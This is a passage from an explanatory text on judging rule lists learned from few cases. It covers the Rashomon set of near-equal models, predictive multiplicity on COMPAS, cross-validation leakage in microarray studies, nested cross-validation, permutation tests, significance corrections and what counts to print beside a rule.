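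According to Dougherty (2001), in *Small sample issues for microarray-based classification*, one unit with $d$ inputs has a VC dimension of $d+1$, and a network with ten inputs and ten units, the size imagined earlier for the weather table, has a dimension of at least 100. Even with 5,000 training cases, the standard bound on how much worse the trained network is than the best network of its size is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Dougherty notes that this is a worst case and that the real situation may be much better. The results of the pretrained networks show that it often is. Part of the reason may be that training on other tables, like assigning shares in advance, favours some patterns before the network sees any of the new table. A random forest is protected in another way. It averages hundreds of trees, so a single lucky condition has little influence on the vote.

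These protections don't help if the user then chooses among many models on the same few cases. Dougherty discusses attempts to use the activity of thousands of genes, measured in perhaps 30 tissue samples, to distinguish two types of cancer. If the types are even moderately different, thousands of sets of genes can give a classifier whose estimated error is zero. Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because its estimates vary a lot in small samples, so some of the many sets will have a low estimated error by luck. The same problem arises when someone trains 50 networks and reports the one with the best cross-validation score.

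Networks can also fit a small sample by chance, but a rule that does so may be harder to doubt. A network gives its user a high accuracy figure, and the user may at least ask how many cases it is based on. A rule also gives a statement about the world, and a reader can usually think of a reason why it should be true. If the 20 coin-flip features were renamed "smokes", "sleeps badly", "lives alone" and so on, and the class were recovery from an illness, whichever feature fit best would sound relevant, because people seldom record features they consider irrelevant. Readers also tend to pay little attention to how few cases a rule covers, as described earlier.

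Knowledge of the subject offers some protection, especially if people use it before they see the rule. Suppose a doctor writes down in advance which direction each of the 20 features should point, and the program may use them only in that direction. The chance that at least one of them is right on 8 or more of the 10 patients falls from 0.90 to 0.68. If the doctor also limits the program to the single most promising feature, the chance falls to 0.055. A doctor who sees only the finished rule can reject it if it points the wrong way, as with the asthma rule, but may instead find an explanation for it.

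The counts printed next to a rule, as suggested earlier, would be more informative if they included how many rules the program had chosen from, as in "no, on 3 of 3 mornings, chosen from 47 possible rules". RIPPER doesn't print this number, and even if it did, the number wouldn't account for whatever its user had tried before.

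## Why several rule lists can fit equally well

A program that searches thousands of candidates prints one list, but some of the lists it rejects may fit almost as well. In 2001 Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which gives four different accounts of the same murder. The competing models form a Rashomon set. For a class of models $F$, such as all lists with at most two rules, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the set as

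$$R_\varepsilon = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\},$$

where $L(f)$ is the share of training cases that $f$ gets wrong, $f^*$ is the model in $F$ with the fewest mistakes, and the user chooses the tolerance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the set contains every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

### Fifteen lists for 14 mornings

In the previous section, we counted 1,129 ways to classify the weather table with at most two "no" rules, each with one or two conditions, and a default of "yes". The familiar list is the only one of these that makes no mistakes. If we change its first rule from "sunny and humid" to "sunny and hot", it makes one mistake, on row 8, which was sunny and humid but mild. Another 13 lists make two mistakes. So the Rashomon set has one member when $\varepsilon$ is 0, two when it is 1/14, and 15 when it is 2/14.

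Without row 8, both lists classify all 13 remaining rows correctly, so the data give no reason to prefer either one. Row 1 gets "no" because it is sunny and humid, or because it is sunny and hot, depending on which list the program prints. The two lists disagree on five of the 22 mornings that are missing from the original table.

If we instead keep row 8 but relabel it "yes", the sunny-and-hot list becomes the only perfect one, and the familiar list misclassifies a row. Relabelling any one of 11 other rows produces a tie between the familiar list and at least one rival. Only relabelling row 10 or row 13 leaves the familiar list as the only best fit. Small changes like these are common in practice. *Data as a Lever* (2025) points out that developers choose between nearly identical datasets whenever they fill in a few missing values or decide how to treat outliers.

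### Listing, counting and sampling good rules

A program can find every good list by using the same branch-and-bound search as CORELS but discarding less. The program in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* discards a partial list only if no extension can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best score. In the weather table, a list that begins "if humidity is normal, then no" already makes six mistakes, so with a tolerance of two mistakes the program can skip every list that begins this way.

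On the COMPAS re-arrest data, with 64 candidate conditions and at most two rules before the default, this search took about 18 minutes and found 23,354 lists within 15 percentage points of the best. Of these, 5,679 were within nine points and 11,446 within ten. The count doubles between nine and ten points because always predicting "no" is about ten points worse than the best list, and thousands of lists do no better than that. A count of "good" lists is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance used.

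The number of rule sets grows so fast that a complete search is often impractical. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, instead estimate how many good rule sets there are. Their program picks a random group of candidate rules and considers only the rule sets that contain, for example, an even number of them, which is about half of all rule sets. Ten such restrictions leave about one in 1,024. The program counts the good rule sets among those, multiplies by 1,024, repeats this with other random groups and takes the median. The same method can also draw a nearly uniform random sample of the good rule sets.

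With 30 candidate rules, the exact counts were 15 for mushrooms, 21 for COMPAS, 364 for voting records and 2,807 for credit applications. The estimate for credit was 2,810. These counts show that the estimate works, but not how many good rule sets exist, because Ciaperoni and colleagues set the score limit for voting and credit so high that a classifier with no rules would have qualified.

Another approach is to learn a rule list from each of many random samples of the data. *Exploring the Rashomon set using rule lists*, a Leiden bachelor's thesis by van Keulen (2025), ran CORELS on 2,000 samples and once on the full training data in each of five rounds of cross-validation. The sample sizes came from Pellegrina and Vandin's guarantee, so each list was probably close to the best. Lists could have up to 13 rules, with one condition per rule.

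| Dataset | Average number of different lists per round | Share of the 2,001 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1,771 | 89% |
| Adult | 1,654 | 83% |
| IJCNN1 | 1,583 | 79% |
| SUSY | 1,113 | 56% |
| Mushroom | 15 | 1% |

Nearly all the lists for a dataset were within about two percentage points of each other in accuracy. On the bank data, nine runs in ten produced a new list, so 1,771 is a lower bound, and more runs would presumably have found many more. The mushroom figure isn't comparable because every run used the same data. The formula required 19,891 cases, but only 6,499 were available.

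Resampling also tends to miss members of the set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found this for decision trees, and its own comparison found the same. For each possible first question in a tree, the PRAXIS program quickly estimates how good the finished tree could be, and drops the question if the estimate falls outside the set's limit. PRAXIS may lose a few good trees because the estimate can be too pessimistic, but in tests it regularly recovered almost all of them and ran orders of magnitude faster than exact programs. Heile and colleagues also prove that a slightly modified version finds every near-best rule list of a given length that tests one feature at a time.

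### From noisy labels to simple models

Rudin, Semenova and their co-authors see a large Rashomon set as good news, because a set with many good models probably includes a simple one. Semenova and colleagues trace large sets to randomness, or noise, in the labels. For example, whether someone is re-arrested within two years depends partly on whether they find a job. The researchers cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

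The argument starts with the effect of noise on a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model has an error rate $e$ of 10%. If we reverse a quarter of all labels at random, its error rate rises to 30%, and the variance of its errors, $\sigma^2 = e(1-e)$, rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

A higher variance makes it easier to overfit. Let $M$ be the number of models whose error on new cases is close to the lowest possible. With probability at least $1-\delta$, none of these models has an error on new cases that exceeds its error on $n$ training cases by more than

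$$\frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{M}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}}.$$

For 1,000 such models and $\delta = 0.05$, reversing a quarter of the labels raises this limit from 5 to 7 percentage points with 1,000 cases and from 20 to 27 points with 100 cases.

The third step depends on the analyst, who notices the overfitting in cross-validation and switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this on four datasets by adding noise and using cross-validation to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth fell as the noise increased.

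Finally, good models make up a larger share of a simple class than of a complex one. The weather table allows 48 lists with at most one "no" rule. The best makes two mistakes, and three of the 48 (6%) are within one mistake of it. With up to two rules, only two of the 1,129 lists (0.2%) are within one mistake of the best. Semenova and colleagues found the same pattern with trees and linear models on 19 datasets. They also proved it for trees, assuming that some features are useless on their own and that every leaf of a good tree is right more often than wrong by a clear margin.

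*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every complex model has a simple one that gives nearly the same predictions. If the Rashomon set of good models contains many complex models whose predictions differ substantially, each has its own simple counterpart, so the set contains many simple models too.

The argument depends mostly on this assumption. If some short list disagrees with the best complex model on at most 2% of cases, that list is at most two points less accurate, however many other good models there are. The assumption can fail, as it does for the tennis player's points total. Every list using only three of the five features disagrees with that total on at least 19% of mornings. Rudin and colleagues themselves say that the set of good models can be tiny when a complicated function determines the labels without noise.

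The experiments support the link between noise and the size of the set. Semenova and colleagues added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets, listed all near-best trees of depth four, and found that the number of trees grew with the noise on average. They acknowledge that the evidence for this link is mostly experimental. Rudin and colleagues also describe a credit dataset on which seven different methods, from a neural network to a readable additive model, classified 70% to 74% of test cases correctly. A tree with seven leaves classified about 72% correctly.

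The third step is weaker than it was in 2023. It shows that a simple model can beat a complex one that overfits, but the pretrained networks described earlier reduce overfitting without being limited to simple patterns. An analyst who uses one of these networks may have no reason to switch to a simpler class of models.

### Why the printed list can be arbitrary

Other researchers worry that if many lists fit equally well, the one a user sees is partly an accident of the search, the settings and the sample. A rule list shows exactly how it makes each prediction, but it may describe the data poorly. Vidal and Ferry conclude that accuracy alone can't justify the choice of a model.

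Using the credit data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much each model's error grew. Scrambling the share of available credit a person was using raised the error of a logistic regression by 23% but did not raise that of the readable additive model. Scrambling an outside agency's risk estimate raised the error of boosted trees by 18% and that of the additive model by 1%. Someone who read only one of these models would get a wrong idea of which features are needed to predict default.

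Good models can also disagree about individual people. Researchers measure this in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the best one, and discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model disagrees with it. For the 15 weather lists, ambiguity is 12/14 and discrepancy only 2/14, because different lists make different mistakes. On the COMPAS data, with a tolerance of one percentage point, *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* reports a discrepancy of 11% and an ambiguity of 29%, which means that almost three defendants in ten would get a different prediction from some list that is practically as accurate.

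Lists slightly further from the best can conflict much more. One of two examples, with an accuracy of 62.5%, is:

1. If the person has a juvenile felony and the current charge is a felony, then yes.
2. If the person has no juvenile misdemeanours and more than three prior offences, then yes.
3. Otherwise no.

The other has an accuracy of 60.9%:

1. If the person is male and has a juvenile record, then yes.
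2. If the person is aged 18 to 20 and has no prior offences, then yes.
3. Otherwise no.

The two lists disagree about 32.5% of the people. A 40-year-old woman with five prior offences and no juvenile record gets "yes" from the first list and "no" from the second.

Noise makes such conflicts possible. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so their disagreements can't outnumber their combined errors. Two models that are each wrong 1% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of cases, but two that are each wrong 35% of the time can disagree on up to 70%. The noise that allows a simple model to be among the most accurate therefore also allows equally accurate models to contradict it.

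But a larger set doesn't always mean more conflict between predictions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the training methods that produced the largest sets on tabular data also gave more consistent predictions. According to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), a small but varied collection of models can reveal nearly as much conflict as about two million trees. An organisation could therefore check, without listing the whole set, whether a person's result depends on the choice of model.

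The two conclusions are compatible. A bank that wants an accurate list it can audit may be satisfied with any list in the set. But a researcher who wants to know why people default can't rely on a single list, and neither can an applicant who is rejected by one list and accepted by another that is equally good.

### Fewer cases, more rivals

With fewer cases, it is harder to tell a good list from a slightly worse one. Suppose two lists disagree on 10% of cases, and the better list is right on 60% of those, so its overall accuracy is two points higher. In a sample of 1,000 cases, the worse list scores higher about 2% of the time. In a sample of 50, it scores higher 25% of the time and ties 17% of the time. Each case in a sample of 50 is worth two percentage points, so a tolerance of one point admits only exact ties. The analyst has to allow a larger margin, which lets in more lists.

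The argument from noise does not help here, because simple models that look accurate are easy to find in a small sample even when the labels are random, as the coin-flip table showed. A large Rashomon set shows only that many models are about as good as the best one, which may itself be useless.

The arbitrariness, however, gets worse in a small sample, because a few cases can decide which list comes first, as row 8 does in the weather table. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that variation in the training data is a source of arbitrary predictions, separate from the choice among good models for one dataset.

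### Letting an expert choose

If several lists fit about equally well, a person can choose among them for reasons that aren't in the data. Rudin and colleagues argue that this helps in practice because experts usually find something wrong with the first readable model they see. Each objection would otherwise require another round of training, but a program that already has the full set of well-fitting models can select those that meet the new requirement. They describe a tool that displays the 1,365 best small trees for the COMPAS data and lets users filter them.

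An expert might notice a problem with the second re-arrest list above, which predicts re-arrest for a 19-year-old woman with no prior offences but not for an otherwise identical woman with five. The expert could exclude this list by requiring that more prior offences never lower the predicted risk.

Rule lists with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that matter to the user. Van Keulen's lists for the Adult income data varied little in accuracy, but more than 80% of them identified a share of the target class at least ten percentage points smaller than the best list did. A user who mainly wants to avoid missing people in that class should choose a list by this share.

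Ciaperoni and colleagues searched a set of 1,409 rule sets for COMPAS to find accurate ones that treat men and women similarly, and random samples from the set gave a good picture of the available range. But the rule set that is fairest on one dataset, like the most accurate one, probably ranks first partly by luck, so its fairness also needs checking on new cases.

### Features that appear in every good list

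Another use of the set is to report what its lists have in common. All 15 of the weather lists use outlook, 11 use humidity, and nine each use wind and temperature. Without outlook, no list in this class makes fewer than four mistakes, only one fewer than always predicting "yes". So the table gives stronger evidence that outlook matters than it gives for any particular rule. The best list doesn't use temperature, but most of the near-best lists do, so the table doesn't show that temperature is irrelevant.

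Ciaperoni and colleagues calculated such shares for 2,003 rule sets on COMPAS and got nearly the same result from a random sample of 400. In van Keulen's study, two features, one of them the length of a phone call, appeared in most of the lists for the bank data, while many other features were interchangeable. For the SUSY data, the same nine features repeatedly appeared together, which helps explain why CORELS found fewer different lists there.

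A feature can be missing from many good lists and still carry important information, if another feature can replace it. If one list uses a person's age and another uses years of work experience, neither feature appears in both, although the lists may rely on the same pattern. The share of good lists that use a feature also depends on the tolerance and on the kinds of rules allowed. With a tolerance of one mistake, the weather set shrinks to two lists, and both use outlook and wind.

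## How to test a rule learned from few cases

An analyst who has picked one rule list from several that fit equally well still needs to know how often it will be wrong on new cases. The simplest check uses only the number of cases a rule covers and how many of those it gets wrong.

### Intervals for a rule fixed in advance

Suppose someone predicted, before seeing the weather table, that people stay in on sunny, humid mornings. The table has three such mornings, and the prediction is right on all of them. If the rule's true error rate is $e$, it gets three out of three right with probability $(1-e)^3$, which falls to 5% when $e$ is 0.63. So the 95% upper limit on the error is 63%. For a rule that is right on $n$ cases out of $n$, the limit is

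$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This gives 78% for the two rainy and windy mornings, and 19% for a whole list that is right on all 14.

If a classifier gets 16 of 20 test cases right, its true accuracy is probably between 58% and 92% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, and between 56% and 94% by a more cautious one. If the classes were in the same proportions as in the weather table, always predicting "yes" would be right 64% of the time. That is within both intervals, so 16 out of 20 wouldn't show that the classifier does better than always predicting "yes".

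These figures all assume that the rule was not chosen using the same cases. When a search has chosen the rule, the limit is too low much more often. If we shuffle the labels of the weather table, a "no" rule is wrong on 64% of new mornings, just above the 63% limit. As calculated earlier, a rule fixed in advance that covers three rows is perfect in only 2.7% of shuffles, but a search through all 47 rules finds a perfect rule covering at least three rows in 28%. The limit for the rule it finds is too low in every one of those shuffles.

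### Cross-validation on a handful of cases

The obvious remedy is to test the rule on cases that the search did not use, but a separate test set needs to be fairly large. Dougherty notes that 25 test cases are needed to guarantee that the standard deviation of the estimated error is at most 0.1. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) found that cross-validation estimated later test performance on medical images more accurately than a single held-out set did, and that the advantage was largest for small samples.

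We can run a leave-one-out test on the weather table, using RIPPER's growing procedure without pruning. In 11 of the 14 rounds, the program rebuilds the same two rules from the other 13 mornings and correctly classifies the one left out. The results of the other three rounds, which leave out rows 6, 8 and 14, depend on how the program breaks ties. Without row 14, for example, the second rule has to come from row 6 alone, and "rainy", "windy" and "cool" have the same gain. If the program starts with "cool", the finished rule misses row 14. The score can therefore be anything from 11 to 14 out of 14 with the same data and method.

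The results of the rounds also depend on each other. Suppose a data set has five "yes" and five "no" cases with useless features, and a classifier always predicts the majority class of its training cases. Leaving out a "yes" leaves four "yes" and five "no", so the classifier wrongly predicts "no". Leaving out a "no" makes it wrongly predict "yes". Leave-one-out therefore gives this classifier 0 out of 10, though it would be right on half of new cases.

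For this reason, we can't put an ordinary interval around a cross-validated score. In *Appropriateness of some resampling-based inference procedures for assessing performance of prognostic classifiers*, Lusa, McShane and colleagues simulated 100 patients with 10,000 gene measurements unrelated to survival. They applied a standard test for a link between the cross-validated predictions and the true classes. The test should have given a false alarm 5% of the time, but it gave one 41% of the time with leave-one-out, 21% with ten parts and 14% with five.

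Researchers disagree about how many parts to split the data into for cross-validation. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, recommend ten because leave-one-out estimates can vary a great deal from sample to sample. But O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove that the main component of the variance doesn't depend on the number of parts, and that under further conditions leave-one-out varies least. Their proof assumes that training cases affect the result mostly individually rather than in combination. Removing one case can make a learned rule depend entirely on another, so rule learners may well violate this assumption, and ten parts is probably the safer choice for them.

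### What repetition can and cannot gain

An analyst can also split the data many times and average the results. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score from a single random split and $\tau$ is the covariance between the scores of two splits, the average over $K$ splits has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

More splits shrink the first term but not the second, which exists because all the splits reuse the same cases. An older approximation sets $\tau$ equal to $\sigma^2$ times the share of cases held out. With a fifth held out, five splits would reduce the variance to 36% of that from a single split and 20 splits to 24%, but it would never fall below 20%.

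Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that repetition helps more than this suggests. On real data, using 20 splits reduced the noise from having few test cases as much as enlarging a single test set by a factor of up to about 11. This measure leaves out how much the trained models differ in quality. Each split also requires training the model again, which is slow for a large neural network. But 20 runs of RIPPER on a small table take almost no time, so there is little reason not to repeat. Repetition cannot correct for the 14 mornings being unusual, though, because every split uses the same 14 mornings.

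### Choosing features before splitting

Letting the test cases influence the model before the split causes a much larger error. Researchers who classify tissue samples by gene activity often start with thousands of genes, keep the few whose activity differs most between the classes, and then cross-validate. They have therefore already used the label of each left-out sample to choose the genes.

Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) measured the effect in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*, using data with no signal. Simon's review of the same year, *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, describes the simulation. Each dataset had 20 samples with random values for 6,000 genes, and the researchers arbitrarily put ten samples in each class, so any classifier should get about ten of the 20 wrong.

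| How they measured the errors | Result |
|---|---|
| On the training samples themselves | no errors in 98.2% of datasets, never more than one |
| Leave-one-out, after choosing genes from all 20 samples | no errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Leave-one-out, choosing genes again in every round | median of 11 errors, range 0 to 20 |

Cross-validating after choosing the genes was hardly better than not cross-validating. The estimates in the last row are correct on average, but their range shows that even a proper estimate can be far off with 20 samples. At least one dataset of pure noise had a perfect score.

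Ambroise and McLachlan found the same problem in published results. They reanalysed 62 colon samples (40 tumours and 22 normal tissues, with 2,000 genes) and 72 leukaemia samples of two types (with 7,129 genes). Earlier work had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify the samples almost perfectly. When they chose three genes using all the samples, the leave-one-out error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for leukaemia. When they chose the genes again in each round of ten-fold cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%. They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times. With the faulty method, a classifier using 128 genes still had an average error close to zero, while the corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%.

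The leukaemia classifier was still good after the correction, so this kind of leak doesn't prove that a finding is false, but it can change a decision. Simon cites a study that predicted whether breast cancers would spread. Among the 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the error rate was 27% with the faulty method and 41% with the proper one. Five years later, Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers* (2008) that researchers still often chose genes before splitting the data.

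RIPPER chooses its own conditions, so rerunning it in each round of cross-validation avoids the worst leakage from the test cases. Information still leaks if the user first looks at all the cases to pick the ten most promising features, or to set the boundary between "mild" and "hot" where it best separates the classes. CORELS needs candidate rules, and selecting them by how well they fit all the cases can also leak information.

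Another leak occurs when rows describing the same person appear in both the training and the test data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) cites a critique of brain-scan studies that split slices from one patient's scan between the two sets. This raised accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Accuracy fell to about 67% when each patient's slices stayed in the same set.

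### Nested cross-validation

Choosing a program's settings by cross-validation causes a milder version of the same problem, because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. Nested cross-validation addresses this by repeating the choice of settings within each training set, without using the cases held out for testing.

Suppose we have 100 patients and want to choose whether each RIPPER rule must cover at least two, five or ten cases. We divide the patients into ten groups and set one group aside. Using only the other 90, we run ten-fold cross-validation for each of the three settings, pick the best and train RIPPER with it on all 90. Then we test the resulting list on the ten patients we set aside. Repeating this for each group takes 10 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 310 runs of RIPPER. The average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of setting. To get the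 list for use, we choose the setting and train RIPPER in the same way on all 100 patients.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, tested validation methods on random noise, where the true accuracy is 50%. When they chose features and settings on all the data and then cross-validated, the estimated accuracy was too high, even with 1,000 cases. Nested cross-validation and a separate test set both gave about 50% at every sample size. Choosing features on all the data inflated the estimate considerably more than choosing settings that way.

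Nested cross-validation doesn't correct for choices an analyst makes outside the program. If the analyst looks at a nested score, changes the list of features and tries again until the score improves, the final score is again the best of several.

### Accuracy in small and large studies

Published studies with larger samples often report lower accuracy, even though more training data should make a classifier better, or at least no worse. Across 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. *Detecting neuroimaging biomarkers for psychiatric disorders* reports that small brain-imaging studies of schizophrenia reached 90% accuracy or more, while no study with over 300 people reached 70%.

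The pattern is weaker in the most recent evidence. Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 264 studies that used machine learning to detect Parkinson's disease, with a median accuracy of 95.3%. The rank correlation between accuracy and sample size was only −0.22 overall and slightly positive for brain imaging. It was −0.38 among studies that relied mainly on cross-validation within their own data and almost zero among those that used a single held-out set. We would expect this difference if cross-validation gave researchers more chances to leak information, though the two groups of studies may differ in other ways.

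Luck and selective publication could produce much of the pattern without any leak. The 2021 paper *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* drew samples of different sizes from the brain scans of 1,868 people. Small samples gave more extreme accuracies, both high and low, mainly because of small test sets rather than small training sets. If journals prefer high accuracies, readers will mostly see the results that were high by chance.

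Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, try to correct published accuracies for both overfitting and publication bias. They assume that true accuracy rises with sample size towards a limit, that overfitting adds an excess which shrinks as the sample grows, and that teams publish only results above some threshold. They estimate the limit by fitting this model to published accuracies. The estimate was 88% for detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, and a later study of 85,721 people reported 91%. For autism, the estimate was 87%, with an interval from 80% to 93%, but a later study of 1,026 people reached only 75%, so even the corrected figure may have been too high.

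### Shuffling the labels

Cross-validation estimates how accurate a classifier is. A permutation test answers a different question: how often would the same search do this well if the features had nothing to do with the class? Lusa and colleagues recommend it as a valid replacement for the tests that failed in their simulation. For RIPPER and the weather table, the procedure is:

1. Fix the settings, the random seeds and the score in advance. The score might be the number of mornings classified correctly in leave-one-out cross-validation, averaged over ten seeds.
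2. Run RIPPER on the real table and record the score.
3. Shuffle the last column, so that the nine "yes" and five "no" labels fall on random mornings, and leave the weather as it is.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled table, including pruning, optimisation and any choice of features or settings.
5. Do steps 3 and 4 many times, and count the shuffles that score at least as well as the real table.

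If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as well, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the possible arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 with 19 shuffles, 0.01 with 99 and 0.001 with 999. A small table also limits how low the p-value can go. Fourteen rows with five "no" labels allow 2,002 arrangements, so the exact p-value can't go below 1/2,002, or about 0.0005. Three cases in each of two classes allow only 20 arrangements, so even a perfect result can't go below 0.05.

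In the earlier count, 138 of the 2,002 arrangements allowed a perfect fit with at most two "no" rules. Because it covered every arrangement, that count is a complete permutation test for this kind of search, with the number of training errors as the score, and it gives p = 0.069. An estimate from 99 random shuffles would typically be off by about 0.025, and one from 999 by about 0.008.

A p-value of 0.069 means that a search this wide would fit unrelated labels perfectly about one time in 14, not that the weather list has a 93% chance of being right. A much lower value would be good evidence that the weather matters, but it wouldn't show which of the near-optimal lists is correct or how accurate any of them is. The test assumes that any label could have fallen on any morning. If neighbouring Saturdays tend to be alike in both weather and play, an analyst should shuffle whole blocks of weeks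 instead.

### Correcting for the number of rules

A permutation test of the whole list doesn't show which of its rules to trust. Geoffrey Webb's 2007 paper *Discovering Significant Patterns* describes two ways to test rules one at a time while limiting the chance of accepting even one false rule.

One correction is to divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of rules the program could have found. With 47 candidates in the weather table, a rule needs a p-value below 0.05/47, or 0.0011. The sunny-and-humid rule fails because its p-value is 0.027. Only a rule that covers all five "no" mornings and no others could pass.

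Webb also requires each condition to be useful, so the sunny-and-humid rule has to beat "sunny" alone and "humid" alone, not just the table's average. Three of the five sunny mornings are "no". If the three humid mornings among them were a random pick from the five, the chance that all three would be "no" is 1/10. The same calculation for adding "sunny" to "humid" gives 4/35, or about 0.11. So the table doesn't give strong evidence that the rule needs both conditions, even before any correction.

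Like the Occam bound, dividing the significance threshold by the number of candidates doesn't account for the overlap between them, so it is safe but often too strict. For the 1,129 rule sets, this correction raises the p-value of a perfect fit from 1/2,002 to 0.56, while the permutation test, which accounts for the overlap, gives 0.069. A year later, Webb proposed a more lenient threshold for short rules than for long ones, because there are fewer short rules. In the weather table, the ten rules with one condition would share half of the 5%, for a threshold of 0.0025 each, and the 37 rules with two conditions would share the other half, for 0.0007 each.

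Webb's other method is to search one part of the data and test the rules it finds on the rest. The correction then counts only the rules tested. Suppose the two classes are equally common and we want to accept a rule that makes no mistakes. If we search 100,000 candidates and test on the same data, the rule must be right on 21 cases. If we instead search one half and test three rules on the other, each needs only six correct cases there, or about 12 in the full data. With 47 candidates, splitting requires more data than testing on the full set, where ten correct cases are enough. Holding data back therefore reduces the number of cases needed only when the search is wide. Half the data may also be too little to find the rule at all.

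### Rules that keep coming back

Another check is to rerun the learner on many slightly different versions of the data and count how often each rule appears. In a bootstrap resample, we draw 14 rows from the table at random, so some rows repeat and others are left out. At least two of the three sunny and humid mornings are present in 72% of such resamples, but the two rainy and windy mornings are both present in only 41%. We should therefore expect the second rule to change or vanish more often. A row that appears twice also counts as two cases, so it can meet a minimum coverage of two on its own. Drawing, say, ten different rows each time avoids this.

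SIRUS, which Clément Bénard and colleagues published in 2021, builds a classifier from rules that recur across many decision trees. It grows each tree on a random sample of the data, with at most two questions on any path. It allows only a few thresholds per numerical feature, usually the points that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Without this limit, "humidity above 83" and "humidity above 84" would count as different rules, and hardly any rule would recur. Each path through a tree becomes a rule. SIRUS keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees, then removes those that repeat information in the others.

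SIRUS averages probabilities over all its rules, so the result isn't a rule list. Each rule gives one probability for cases that satisfy its conditions and another for all other cases. Suppose SIRUS kept only the two weather rules. The first gives a "no" probability of 3/3 on sunny, humid mornings and 2/11 otherwise, and the second gives 2/2 on rainy, windy mornings and 3/12 otherwise. A sunny, humid morning then gets (1 + 0.25)/2, or 63%, and an overcast one gets 22%. This is easy with two rules, but a reader of 15 rules would have to average 15 numbers.

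A rule that recurs in most resamples can still be a fluke, so stability is only weak evidence that the rule is true. All the resamples come from the same 14 mornings, so a strong accidental pattern in the table will appear in most of them. The asthma rule would also have recurred, because the hospitals' treatment of those patients affected all the data. A useful rule may recur rarely if another feature can stand in for one of its conditions, so instability is a good reason to distrust a rule's exact wording.

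### Collecting new cases

The most convincing test is to write the rule down and then apply it to cases collected afterwards. Because the rule was fixed in advance, its intervals are valid again, and we can use them to plan how many cases to collect. To show with 95% confidence that a rule is wrong less than 10% of the time, we need 29 cases covered by the rule with no mistakes, 46 with one or 61 with two.

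These numbers refer to cases that the rule covers. Sunny and humid mornings make up 3 of the 14 in the table. At that rate, finding 29 of them would take about 135 Saturdays, or more than two and a half years. Finding as many for the rainy-and-windy rule would take nearly four years. A test of the whole list can use every morning. If the list's true accuracy is 80%, about 50 new mornings would give an 80% chance of showing that it beats always predicting "yes", which is right 64% of the time. Estimating the list's accuracy to within five percentage points would take about 250 mornings.

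Testing a rule on new cases from the same source doesn't show whether it works elsewhere. Only 20 of the 264 Parkinson's studies tested a model on an independent group of people. In ten studies, Pinto Neto and Pinho could compare performance within the original data to performance outside it, and performance was lower outside in eight. The AUC of one random forest that used blood or similar laboratory measurements fell from 0.83 to 0.72 at another university.

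When new cases are expensive, prior knowledge matters more. Suppose a real rule is right 90% of the time, a useless one is right 50% of the time, and the rule being tested has been right on all eight new cases. A real rule would do this 43% of the time and a useless one 0.4%, so the result favours the rule being real by 110 to 1. If experts had good reason to give the rule an even chance beforehand, it's now 99% likely to be real. If it was one of 100 candidates and only one was real, the probability is only 53%. It's hard to state the prior probability honestly, so an analyst should write it down before running the search.

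### What to print beside a rule

Besides the counts and the number of candidates suggested earlier, a rule's record should state how anyone has tested it. For the two weather rules, the full record would be:

| | Sunny and humid: no | Rainy and windy: no |
|---|---|---|
| Mornings covered | 3 | 2 |
| Errors | 0 | 0 |
| Upper limit on error if fixed in advance | 63% | 78% |
| Candidate rules searched | 47 | 47 |
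| Perfect "no" rules with this coverage when labels are random, on average | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Resamples containing at least two of its mornings | 72% | 41% |
| New mornings tested | 0 | 0 |

The results for the whole list need recording too. The list got all 14 mornings right in training and 11 to 14 right in leave-one-out cross-validation, depending on ties. A permutation test over 1,129 rule sets gave p = 0.069. The default rule needs its own counts, nine mornings and no errors, because it decides most cases and is easy to overlook.

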